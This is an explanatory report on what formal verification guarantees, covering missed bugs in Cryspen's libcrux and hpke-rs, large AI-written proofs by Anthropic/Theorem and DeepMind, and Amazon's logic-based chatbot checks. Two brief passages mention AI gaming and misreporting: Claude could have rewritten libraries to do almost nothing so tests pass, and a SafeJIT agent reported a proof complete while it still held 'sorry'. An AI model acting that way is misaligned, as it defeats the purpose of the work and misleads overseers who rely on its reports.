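*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification, nine in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. One of the nine, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in Signal. The paper calls the company CE Labs. According to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), that is the name of a business Cryspen spun off in June 2026.

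### A counter that went back to zero

The most serious bug in unverified code was in hpke-rs, a library that can encrypt a long series of messages with one key. Each message needs a number, called a nonce, that never repeats with that key. Hpke-rs calculated the nonce from a 32-bit counter, which would return to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages, and the library would start reusing nonces. With one common cipher, nonce reuse lets an attacker forge messages. The Wi-Fi attack on WPA2 also relied on nonce reuse, which it caused by resetting a counter.

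The programmers had included a check, but it compared the counter with a limit that a 32-digit counter could never reach. Test versions of the program would have stopped with an error, but the versions customers run would have continued without reporting one.

RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the bug's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 0.6.0 as the fixed version. An application would have to send billions of messages in a single session to trigger the bug, so most applications were probably never at risk. A proof that the cipher itself is correct could not have revealed the bug, because the cipher worked as specified on the nonces it received.

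### A specification with the wrong number

Libcrux includes ML-KEM, a standard method for two devices to agree on a secret key. ML-KEM is designed to resist future quantum computers. It works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and compresses some of them to save space. To restore a number compressed to 4 binary digits, the receiving device multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number.

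A program can round by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the remainder. Here the divisor is 16, so it should add 8. The number 1 then becomes 3,337 divided by 16, which gives 208. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* explains that libcrux's specification added 1,664 instead, which turned 1 into 312 and 0 into 104. Adding 1,664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, but the specification used it for decompression too.

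Libcrux's program used the right formula, so the mistake in the specification did not affect users. Because the two differed, an attempt to prove that the program matched the specification should have failed and alerted the engineers. The error survived for 18 months because the build accepted the relevant proof without checking it. Symbolic Software argues that complete proofs would have shown the program to be correct against the wrong definition, but that would be true only if the program had the same mistake.

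Symbolic Software also slightly overstates the error by saying the specification is wrong for every input. When ML-KEM compresses numbers to 11 binary digits, the two formulas agree on more than two-thirds of inputs, including 0.

### How a module can be listed as verified without a checked proof

F*, the proof assistant used for libcrux, sends many of the claims it has to check to a separate program called a solver. Developers can tell F* to "admit" a module, which means accepting those claims without running the solver on them. This saves time during development, since some proofs are slow to check.

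By default, Libcrux's build instructions skipped the full proof check for a group of modules that were slow to verify. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that turned the full check on. One of these modules, which converts stored bytes back into numbers, had "yes" in all three columns of Cryspen's status table, including the one for correctness. But a comment at the top of the module's file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* had not fully checked its proofs.

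One function in the module reads numbers stored in 12 binary digits, which range from 0 to 4,095. Its proof included the false statement that each number fits in a single binary digit and so must be 0 or 1. A developer had apparently copied the statement from the one-digit version of the function. A full check should have rejected it, so the "yes" for correctness was wrong from the day the developer added it.

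flyingpenguin, a blog that strongly supports Kobeissi, says that the build checked proofs for only 58.4 percent of the ML-KEM code in use, and for none of the code written specially for the ARM processors in phones. A buyer who relied on the status table would not have known this.

### Five ways for a bug to escape

Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarizes them, and the table gives an example of each.

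| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Code for a particular processor behaves differently from the model | The stand-in for a missing instruction corrupted results on some computers |
| The code that uses verified functions leaves out a necessary check | Hpke-rs did not reject a shared secret consisting entirely of zeros |
| The specification leaves out something that users need | The rules for one type of signature let an outsider turn a valid signature into a second valid one |
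| The code that connects verified functions has a mistake | A step in the wrong place made new signing keys slightly less random |
| The specification or proof is wrong | ML-KEM's specification added the wrong number when rounding |

The all-zero secret matters because an attacker can force that value and then predict the key. RustSec's *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret* (2026) notes that the fault affected hpke-rs only when applications combined it with RustCrypto, a different cryptographic library, and not when they combined it with libcrux.

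Kobeissi's audit method needs only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. An auditor first searches the code and build scripts for anything that excludes a module from proof or accepts it unchecked. The auditor then compares the specification with the published standard, especially its constants and limits, and confirms that the proofs reach the solver. The last step is to compare the company's public claims with the build settings. The method suits cryptography because official standards define what the code should compute, but most business software has no such standard.

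Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reports five more bugs, this time mostly in software for secure internet connections. One program, Bertie, had been the subject of formal verification research, but it accepted a certificate from any server without checking whose it was. An impostor could therefore pose as any website, even if the encryption worked perfectly.

### Cryspen's defense

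Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, answered the first findings within a week. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) says the guarantees cover only the verified modules. Users still have to trust the compiler, the proof tools and all the unverified code, which need ordinary testing and review. He adds that libcrux is an early release and that Cryspen has not yet verified all of it.

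Bhargavan's best evidence is HACL*, an older verified library that he helped create and that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generated about 135,000 lines of low-level code from 245,000 lines of verified F*, and added 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. He says most of the bugs reported in nine years of use were in this unverified code. That is an impressive record, although he doesn't give an exact number of bugs.

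However, the HACL* team twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. This suggests that valid proofs had confirmed code that did the wrong thing. HACL* is therefore a better example of the danger of a wrong specification than libcrux's rounding error, because libcrux's program used the right formula.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The same day, Symbolic Software reported three mistakes in the ML-KEM specification and proofs. Both sides have a point. None of the three mistakes made the running program give a wrong answer, and bshastry's *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* describes about 10 million test runs that found no difference between libcrux's ML-KEM and other implementations. But Cryspen had listed modules as verified when their proofs were unchecked. Bhargavan's statement that every change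 "must reverify all the code" also conflicts with the build settings that Symbolic Software found.

He said that Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation that week to describe the guarantees more exactly, and was clarifying its policy on security advisories. He wrote that he had learned to resist "the temptation of simplifying things too much" when trying to reach a larger audience. In its introduction to *libcrux*, Cryspen makes a more modest claim than "the highest level of assurance". It lists the tools the developers used to verify the code, and asks anyone who wants to use libcrux in a live system to contact them.

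### The quarrel over disclosure

Kobeissi's firm submitted four fixes to Cryspen's public code repositories in early February and published its findings almost immediately. The firm says Cryspen closed the submissions, blocked it and called its conduct "irresponsible", then adopted the same fixes a few days later without crediting it. Bhargavan asked reviewers to report security problems by email and to be patient while Cryspen investigates. Private reporting is common in the security industry because it gives a company time to protect its users before attackers learn of a flaw.

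Cryspen did credit Kobeissi in its security advisories for libcrux and hpke-rs, both of which are in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had rated the nonce bug as only medium in severity. According to flyingpenguin, Cryspen submitted its own advisories to RustSec in late March with the severity ratings that Kobeissi had proposed.

Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the dispute. Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits and formal verification, and some of its posts about Cryspen end by inviting readers to hire the firm. The firm also presents "free of bugs" as its own paraphrase of Cryspen's marketing, then later puts the phrase in quotation marks as if Cryspen had written it. But readers don't need to trust Kobeissi on the main technical findings, because the code is public and anyone can check the arithmetic in the specification.

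### Faults in the translation tool

Cryspen uses hax to translate Rust programs into F*. Klaus and colleagues used the same tool to translate Rust into Lean, but only for simple functions. In April, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) described five small programs with security gaps that neither hax nor ordinary tests revealed. Kobeissi wrote the programs to demonstrate weaknesses in hax, so the gaps are not bugs in libcrux.

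One program should set a particular digit of a secret key to 0 but sets it to 1 by mistake. The next line adds an assumption that the digit is 0, which F* uses as an axiom but which has no effect when the program runs. Because the axiom contradicts the code, F* accepts every later claim about the function. Hax deliberately allows such assumptions so that developers can postpone part of a proof, and an auditor can find them with a text search.

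Loops that repeat until some condition holds are a less visible problem. To prove anything useful about such a loop, F* needs a number that gets smaller on each pass. If the developer doesn't provide one, hax uses 0 on every pass, so the number never gets smaller and F* can't complete a useful proof. ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, relies on a loop like this to discard signatures that would leak the secret key.

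Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that F* fully accepted three of the five programs. The other two, which contain loops, failed the full check for an unrelated technical reason, so they aren't examples of F* approving a dangerous program. Symbolic Software agrees that hax works as claimed for simple functions whose loops run a fixed number of times.

The firm says it told hax's developers about the loop problem before publishing, and that the fix takes one line. Bhargavan had already listed hax in February among the tools that need careful review and testing. Cryspen did not address the findings when it announced in June that it would concentrate on verification tools. Developers can also avoid such a translator by proving theorems about the compiled program, as Google DeepMind has since done for Signal's software in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues,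 2026).

### How other vendors describe their proofs

Kobeissi found the same five types of failure when he examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but he thought Amazon handled them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon says that its proofs cover only parts of the library, runs them automatically after every code change, and records what it has verified for which processors.

The published limits can be substantial. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, a paper about Amazon's proofs, explains that they cover only certain fixed input sizes, which the researchers chose to exercise every branch of the code. A customer who knows this can test other sizes.

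However, good documentation doesn't prevent bugs. ICMC's *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026) describes integer overflows that verification missed in mlkem-native, a version of ML-KEM that Amazon's library uses. Apple acknowledges that the proofs it has published about its own cryptographic code assume a correct compiler, according to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next gen attacks*.

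Cryspen's researchers were among the most experienced in the field, so a vendor's expertise is not enough to show that a particular product is verified. The log of a full proof run is better evidence than a status table, because it records which modules the tools checked and for which version of the code, while the table records what somebody believed when they last edited it.

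## What have the largest AI-written software proofs established?

In the autumn of 2026, AI models wrote two very large sets of proofs about software. On October 22, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem presented about 180 million lines of proof covering 123 open-source libraries. On November 10, Google DeepMind presented several million lines about the messaging software Signal. Both sets of theorems are about compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler or a translator such as hax. But these are small test programs, so the results are narrower than they first appear.

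### Turning tests into theorems

OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. It relies on short test programs, maintained by each library's developers, that pass random data to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the process:

1. A compiler combines the library and the test into one program for a RISC-V processor. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory.
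2. Software generates a specification from that program and from Theorem's models of the processor and of Linux. The specification requires, in essence, that the test always passes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem about the patched version.

Without the added checks, a program could read the wrong part of memory and still finish normally, so a proof that it never crashes would be of little use for security. Some tests also check results, for instance that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, and in those cases the theorem covers the result too.

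Because the developers wrote the tests for another purpose, Claude could not make its work easier by choosing a weak specification, a common problem with AI-written proofs. It could still have cheated by rewriting a library to do almost nothing, since such a library would never crash. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every patch.

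Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One bug in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Finding these bugs may be the project's most useful result, because a fix in the source code helps every user of the library, whatever processor they have. But until the developers adopt a fix, users still have the old version, which the theorem does not cover.

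OpenNET also describes two smaller experiments with stronger specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the zlib format, which is a better guarantee than lean-zip's round-trip theorem. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. To test the interpreter against the standard one, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results matched for 99.95 percent of the programs, and the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases.

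### A proof about one way of using a library

Lim and colleagues, who study fuzzing and verification at the National University of Singapore, argue that a fuzz test makes a poor specification. A typical test calls a few of the library's functions in a fixed order, so the theorem covers only that way of using the library.

They illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in chunks. Suppose a block of data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes, then another 40. Only 24 bytes are left, so the library should return those 24. Instead, it mistakenly checks the second request against the full 64 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end of the block. The library's test opens the data, reads once and closes it. A proof that this test never crashes would be correct for every input under 64 MB, yet any program that read twice could trigger the bug.

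They examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs Anthropic and Theorem had made public. On average, the tests called 22.1 percent of the functions each library offers to other programs. The figure was below 10 percent for 15 of the 29.

These percentages probably understate the coverage. They count only functions that appear in the test itself, and one function can call many others. A test of a library that reads a data format might call little more than the main reading function, but that is where malicious data is most likely to arrive. The published proofs are for tests that passed without any change to the code, so these libraries may not be typical of all 123.

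The basic objection still holds, and Lim and colleagues have some direct evidence for it. They used AI agents to write new tests that turn each input into a sequence of permitted calls, in any order and of any length. These tests call 89.3 percent of the functions on average. Running them as ordinary fuzz tests revealed new bugs, but the paper doesn't count or describe them.

A proof about one of the new tests would cover every program that uses the library as its documentation requires. Lim and colleagues have not produced such a proof, and they expect it to be much harder. The prover has to find a condition that stays true after any permitted call, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the data", and prove that every function preserves it, rather than follow one short sequence of calls. They have published the tests as a challenge for other researchers.

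### Signal's encryption in a test program

DeepMind's AlphaProof Code is a system of AI agents that write proofs in Lean. For the Signal project, the researchers used a small command-line program that uses libsignal, the library that contains Signal's encryption code, to start a conversation between two people and exchange messages. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the theorems are about this program as compiled for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones.

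Human experts decided what to prove, and agents based on Google's Gemini wrote the proofs, according to Schock's *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (2026). Under the theorems, outsiders cannot read or forge messages. The theorems also cover forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that the thief is locked out again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys.

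All of this depends on assumptions about the underlying cryptography, which come in two forms:

- In a computational proof, the attacker is any program with a realistic amount of computing power. The theorem says, roughly, that breaking the system would require breaking one of its basic methods, such as the cipher.
- In a symbolic proof, the cryptography is perfect. Someone without the key learns nothing at all from an encrypted message. This makes it easier to analyze how the messages fit together, but the proof cannot reveal a weakness in the cipher.

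DeepMind's computational proofs deal only with attackers who have ordinary computers. The evidence for protection against future quantum computers is a symbolic proof that covers only the secrecy of the opening handshake. A company that advertised Signal as "proved secure against quantum computers" on this basis would leave out both restrictions.

Even so, the result goes well beyond the 2005 Wi-Fi proof, because a proof about compiled code has to account for what the program does with its keys.

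The researchers also tested their theorems by reintroducing two previously fixed bugs into copies of the program. In each case, AlphaProof Code proved that the faulty copy violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failed proof would be, but it concerns only two bugs that the researchers already knew about.

The work took four weeks, and the agents flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for closer human review. Lean's kernel checked the proofs, which makes that share less worrying. The roughly 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor model most need human attention. That is a lot to review, about four times the length of the xv6 operating system.

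Published figures for the size of the whole proof differ. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives "over three million lines" in the summary of DeepMind's announcement. EconoTimes, which reports on the accompanying paper, gives about 6.5 million, and *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) gives 6 million. The summary may count only some of the files or use an earlier total. The difference does not affect what the theorems guarantee.

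Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work increased his confidence in the privacy that Signal's code provides. Signal employees had given DeepMind feedback on its methods, so he was well informed but not an outside reviewer.

### The two scope statements

The table sets out each claim in full.

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check | Outsiders cannot read or forge messages, even after some thefts of keys; separately, the handshake stays secret from a quantum attacker |
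| Artifact | Compiled RISC-V programs for 239 tests of 123 libraries, some of them patched | One compiled AArch64 program that uses libsignal |
| Inputs covered | Every input under 64 MB | Starting one-to-one conversations and exchanging messages |
| Main assumptions | The processor and Linux behave as modeled; the program has one thread and a fixed amount of memory | The processor behaves as modeled; the basic cryptographic methods are secure, or perfect in the symbolic proofs |
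| Checked by | Rocq's kernel | Lean's kernel |
| Left out | Other ways of using the libraries, programs with several threads, faulty hardware | Key generation and the rest of libsignal |

Anthropic and Theorem can raise the 64 MB limit by changing one number and repeating the proof. But allowing several threads, so that parts of a program can run at the same time, would require a new model.

The Signal proof doesn't cover key generation. This omission is important because even perfect encryption doesn't help if an attacker can guess the keys. The audit of libcrux found a bug in key-generation code.

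### Headlines and theorems

Anthropic says that Claude "formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries". This is true in the sense that the test programs contain code from those libraries. But many readers will take it to mean that the libraries are secure, as did at least one news outlet, which ran a headline about verifying "123 Open Source Libraries". A more accurate summary would be that Claude proved that 239 tests of 123 libraries cannot fail on inputs under 64 MB.

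Anthropic creates a similar impression in its introduction, where it writes that "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs" and that formal verification could provide this guarantee. The project's proofs don't provide it, because a library could return the wrong answer every time and still pass a test that looks only for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the scope much more exactly in its headline and adds that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

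DeepMind's title, "Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol", is too broad, as the theorems leave out parts of Signal. It also understates the result, since the theorems cover working code and a protocol is only a design. The summary below the title is more accurate because it refers to "the core cryptographic protections in Signal down to machine instructions", but it omits that these instructions belong to a test program. Ganglani also points out that DeepMind did not prove that Signal has zero bugs.

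The line counts don't help a reader judge what these proofs established. Anthropic's proofs run to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Some of that length comes from working in machine code, where even a simple operation takes many small steps. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes another machine-code proof by AI agents, 75 times the size of the code it covers, and notes that much of it is easy but long.

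A much shorter proof can establish a stronger property. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to help prove that 16,700 lines of cryptographic code are safe and compute the right results. Their proof has 237,000 lines, while Anthropic's total is about 760 times larger. Their theorems are about the source code, so users still have to trust the compiler and the tool that translates Rust into Lean.

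### The programs that people use

Few people run the programs that Anthropic and Theorem verified. Anthropic says that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the processor types in ordinary computers and phones. The verified programs are for RISC-V and are statically linked, meaning each contains its own copy of the library. Most programs load a shared copy from the user's computer when they start, and that copy may be a different version. A theorem about the RISC-V program doesn't apply to programs that differ from it in either way.

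The proofs are still some evidence about the ordinary versions, because a compiler produces the verified and ordinary versions from the same source code, and many memory errors would appear in both. But nobody has proved the ordinary versions correct, so a company should not describe this inference as a proof.

DeepMind's program is closer to everyday use because it is compiled for the type of processor in most phones. But the Signal app is a different and much larger program. The theorem would not cover, for example, a mistake in how the app calls libsignal, which was a common type of failure in the libcrux audit.

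Restrictions on the processor may not last long. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a program for x86 processors (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The program uses glibc, the standard supporting library on most Linux computers, instead of the simpler musl library that Anthropic used. Zellic had started the project only in mid-September.

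The change makes proofs considerably harder. Before a simple program reaches its own code, glibc on x86 typically runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl on RISC-V. To compare two pieces of text, the musl version takes 14 instructions, while the glibc version in Zellic's proof has 316, with 45 jumps between them.

Zellic's theorem also holds only under narrow conditions. It assumes the exact processor of the company's test machine, and it allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up. It applies only to a statically linked program with a single thread, two restrictions that Anthropic's proofs also have. Zellic calls the release a research preview and plans further posts about its results.

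### Rechecking the proofs

Anthropic has invited outsiders to check its work, but proofs are public for only 32 of the 123 libraries. For the other 91, a buyer has to rely on the company's word. Anthropic may have a good reason to withhold these proofs, since a proof about a patched program could reveal the bug to attackers before users have the fix. It has also published trusted components and the specifications that Claude could not prove, which lets readers see where the method failed.

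DeepMind has released its verification files on GitHub, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026). An outsider can therefore run Lean's kernel on the proofs and list the axioms they use.

Rerunning proofs of this size takes a lot of computing power. The SafeJIT project ran its proofs on a machine with 128 processor cores, and some individual proofs took tens of minutes of processor time. Rerunning them can still be worthwhile, because an agent's report can be wrong. One of SafeJIT's agents reported that it had proved a result when the proof still contained "sorry", though it noticed and fixed this in its next step.

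Reading the theorem takes much less work. A fuzz test is usually short, so a programmer can compare it with how their own product uses the library. If the product calls functions the test never calls, or calls the same ones in a different order, the proof doesn't cover that use.

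## What is guaranteed when a chatbot's answers are checked by logic?

A logical check on a chatbot's answer covers only the versions of the answer and the rules that have been translated into formal logic. AI models usually do both translations, so a mistranslation can lead the system to approve a wrong answer.

### From a policy document to a verdict

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which companies can add to their chatbots, are an unusually well-documented product of this kind. An, Bayless and colleagues, almost all of whom work for Amazon, explain how the checks work in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

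| Step | Who or what does it | Is the result proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the policy document into logical rules | An AI model | No |
| Review, test and correct the rules | The customer's staff, if they choose to | No |
| Translate each question and answer into the same logic | Three AI models, separately | No |
| Compare the three translations | A solver, which is software that tests logical formulas | Yes, but all three can share a mistake |
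| Test the answer against the rules | The solver | Yes, for the translated answer and rules |

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10 percent. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 percent off. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no.

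The chatbot's answer seems right because the visit costs $35.75 without credits, but with 15 credits the total is $35.34. Two older AI models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted it. The solver found the cheaper option because it searches all the combinations that the rules allow, which is the main advantage of using logic here.

The verdict in this case was "satisfiable", meaning the answer could be true or false depending on unstated facts. The solver reports "valid" if the answer must be true under the rules and "invalid" if it must be false. "Impossible" means the facts in the question contradict the rules. Without this verdict, the solver could report any answer to such a question as "valid", just as a proof assistant accepts a vacuous theorem. The product can also report that the translations disagreed, that it couldn't translate the text, or that the text was too long.

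An and colleagues got an "impossible" verdict when they tested Ryanair's refund policy. The policy says that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions much later. The AI model turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions. A question about a passenger who was denied boarding, and was therefore owed a refund, exposed the conflict. If the model had missed the exception altogether, there would have been no conflict, and the solver could have "proved" that the passenger was owed nothing.

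Some problems come from the policy itself. Ryanair's policy says passengers may get a refund if their flight is at least five hours late. It doesn't make clear whether this includes those who waited and flew anyway, so somebody at the company has to decide.

Even a correct verdict is weak evidence that a translation into logic is right. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examined 950 AI-written translations of problems stated in ordinary language. In 260 cases, the translation differed in meaning from a reference translation, but the solver gave the same verdict for both. For instance, turning "greater than" into "less than" can leave the verdict unchanged. This is not an error rate for Amazon's product, because the translations came from other systems and the sample left out any that the solver couldn't process.

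Singh and colleagues trained an AI model to spot unfaithful translations. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, it scores the faithful one higher about 96 percent of the time. The model would be a useful extra check, but its score is a statistical judgment, not a proof.

Another approach is to give an AI model less to translate. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a system that checks financial claims using numbers from companies' official filings. The system permits only calculations that come from the question, the filing or a documented financial definition.

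### Amazon's 99 percent

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced the product in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), which offered "a verifiable proof" that an AI model's response is accurate. AWS added a percentage at the full launch in August 2025, when *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" (large language models, the AI models behind chatbots). The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), changed the wording to "verification accuracy".

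None of these announcements identifies the data behind the figure. The closest published evidence is An and colleagues' paper, which reports more than 99 percent "soundness", a different measure from accuracy. The paper's first version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), appeared under the same title three months after the launch.

In the audit of SP1 Hypercube, soundness meant that a system never accepts a forbidden step. Here it is the percentage of all checked answers that were not wrongly approved. A product that approved nothing would score 100 percent. An and colleagues acknowledge that cautious products score higher on this measure and that it is incomplete on its own.

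The researchers tested the product on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, running each three times. The product should have approved 377 of the answers. The other 186 were wrong, incomplete, contradictory or impossible to settle from the document. The researchers had created most of these faulty answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or changing "yes" to "no". They note that real chatbots may make different mistakes. Nobody had corrected the AI-written rules before the test.

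| Method | Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | Faulty answers approved, out of 558 | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's product, all three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| Amazon's product, two of three must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% |
| Amazon's product, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three AI judges without a solver, all must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |

In its strictest setting, the product approved only 15 percent of the correct answers. It made the right decision in 42.4 percent of all cases, which is what "accuracy" normally means. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were faulty, or about one in 18. If AWS based its advertised claim of "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" on this test, the claim is badly misleading. AWS may have used a different test, but then it should say which one.

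The solver applies the same logic in the first three rows of the table. The rows differ in how many translations have to agree, and the number of faulty approvals varies with that requirement. Buliani and colleagues write that "There is no confidence interval" for a "valid" verdict, which is true only of the solver's step. The product as a whole has a measurable error rate, like any other system that relies on AI models to read text.

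An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that a bank suffers more from wrongly telling customers they qualify for a loan at 0 percent interest than from sending some correct answers to a human for review. The chatbot can also revise a rejected answer using the solver's explanation. With real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers rated valid from 9 to 46 percent.

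Revision also gives a faulty answer more chances to pass the check. An and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of revision on the test data, then used two other AI-based methods to judge the final answers. The product's soundness was 89.9 percent by one method and 93.9 percent by the other. Those methods were themselves less reliable in the main test, so the true figure is uncertain.

Human review of the rules seems to help a lot. Before anyone corrected the Ryanair rules, the product approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 faulty ones. After reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the faulty ones. But 18 faulty answers are too few to show that the error rate is close to zero, and the reviewers held back only about a third of the test questions while correcting the rules.

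Outsiders can't repeat Amazon's main test because its data are not public, and none appears to have published an error rate for the product. In *The cure?* (2025), tecRacer, a consultancy that works with AWS, describes a small trial. It wrote a policy for an imaginary insurer that covers damage by up to 50 zombies, then used the product to check the answer that a client with 51 was not covered. One run returned "valid" and the two rules that supported the verdict. Another run, on what tecRacer calls the very same data, reported that the translation was ambiguous. The trial provides little evidence about accuracy, but it shows that the translation can vary from run to run.

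AWS was still advertising the 99 percent figure in June 2026. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) promises "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". A week later, AWS acknowledged in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy. It also introduced a tool that keeps changing the rules until they pass the customer's tests. Customers who use it should withhold some tests from the tool, because rules adjusted to fit one set of questions may still be wrong about others.

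### What the percentages mean for 10,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong. A check that is 99 percent accurate on both right and wrong answers would pass 5 of the wrong ones and reject 95 of the 9,500 right ones. If it caught only 80 percent of the wrong answers, it would pass 100 of them.

| Check | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate on both kinds | 5 | 95 |
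| Catches 80% of wrong answers, passes 99% of right ones | 100 | 95 |
| Performs as Amazon's product did in its strictest setting | About 9 | About 8,080 |

The second check lets through 20 times as many wrong answers as the first, yet it is still about 98 percent accurate overall. A single accuracy figure hides the difference because most of the answers were right to begin with, so even a check that approved everything would be 95 percent accurate.

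The third check would have a soundness of 99.9 percent, even though it would reject 85 percent of the right answers. Few wrong answers would pass, but someone would have to revise or review more than 8,500 answers. With human-corrected rules, the check would probably reject fewer. A buyer therefore needs to know both the share of wrong answers that pass and the share of right answers that the check rejects, preferably measured on the buyer's own questions.

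### Harmonic's guarantee in mathematics

Harmonic makes a bolder promise about Aristotle, its system for mathematics. Its chief executive, Tudor Achim, said "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations" within the "quantitative reasoning domains" that Aristotle supports, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*.

The guarantee is strong when someone has already stated the theorem in Lean. Aristotle may fail to find a proof, but Lean will reject a flawed one unless it exploits a bug or adds an axiom, and there are good tests for both.

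The guarantee is weaker when a user asks a question in English. Aristotle must translate the question into a theorem, and Lean doesn't check whether that theorem is what the user meant. If someone asked what 7 divided by 2 is, a system that translated the question using natural numbers could prove in Lean that the answer is 3, because dividing natural numbers in Lean drops the remainder. A user who can read Lean could spot this, but people often ask in English because they can't read Lean.

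In a Hacker News discussion started by cod1r, a Harmonic employee acknowledged this condition, writing that a Lean proof leaves no doubt, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". Harmonic also corrected many faulty translations in MiniF2F, a set of problems for testing AI provers, including several theorems that had become trivial or impossible in Lean. The studies of translation found that the best current AI models rarely mistranslate textbook mathematics, so the risk of mistranslation is probably shrinking, but Achim's guarantee doesn't cover it.

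Even if a question is translated correctly, the proof may not answer what was intended if the original question has a mistake. In November 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a statement listed as Paul Erdős's problem 124. Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

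The proof was sound, and a Harmonic mathematician believed that the Lean statement covered the problem as written. But Erdős had left out a key condition when he wrote the problem down, so Aristotle solved a much easier version than Erdős intended. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that the version without the condition follows from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a proof within hours.

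### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal publishers made similar promises about tools that don't use logic. These tools search a legal database and give the results to an AI model, which writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its product "does not make up facts".

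For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three such tools between March and May 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not pick ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no proper citations.

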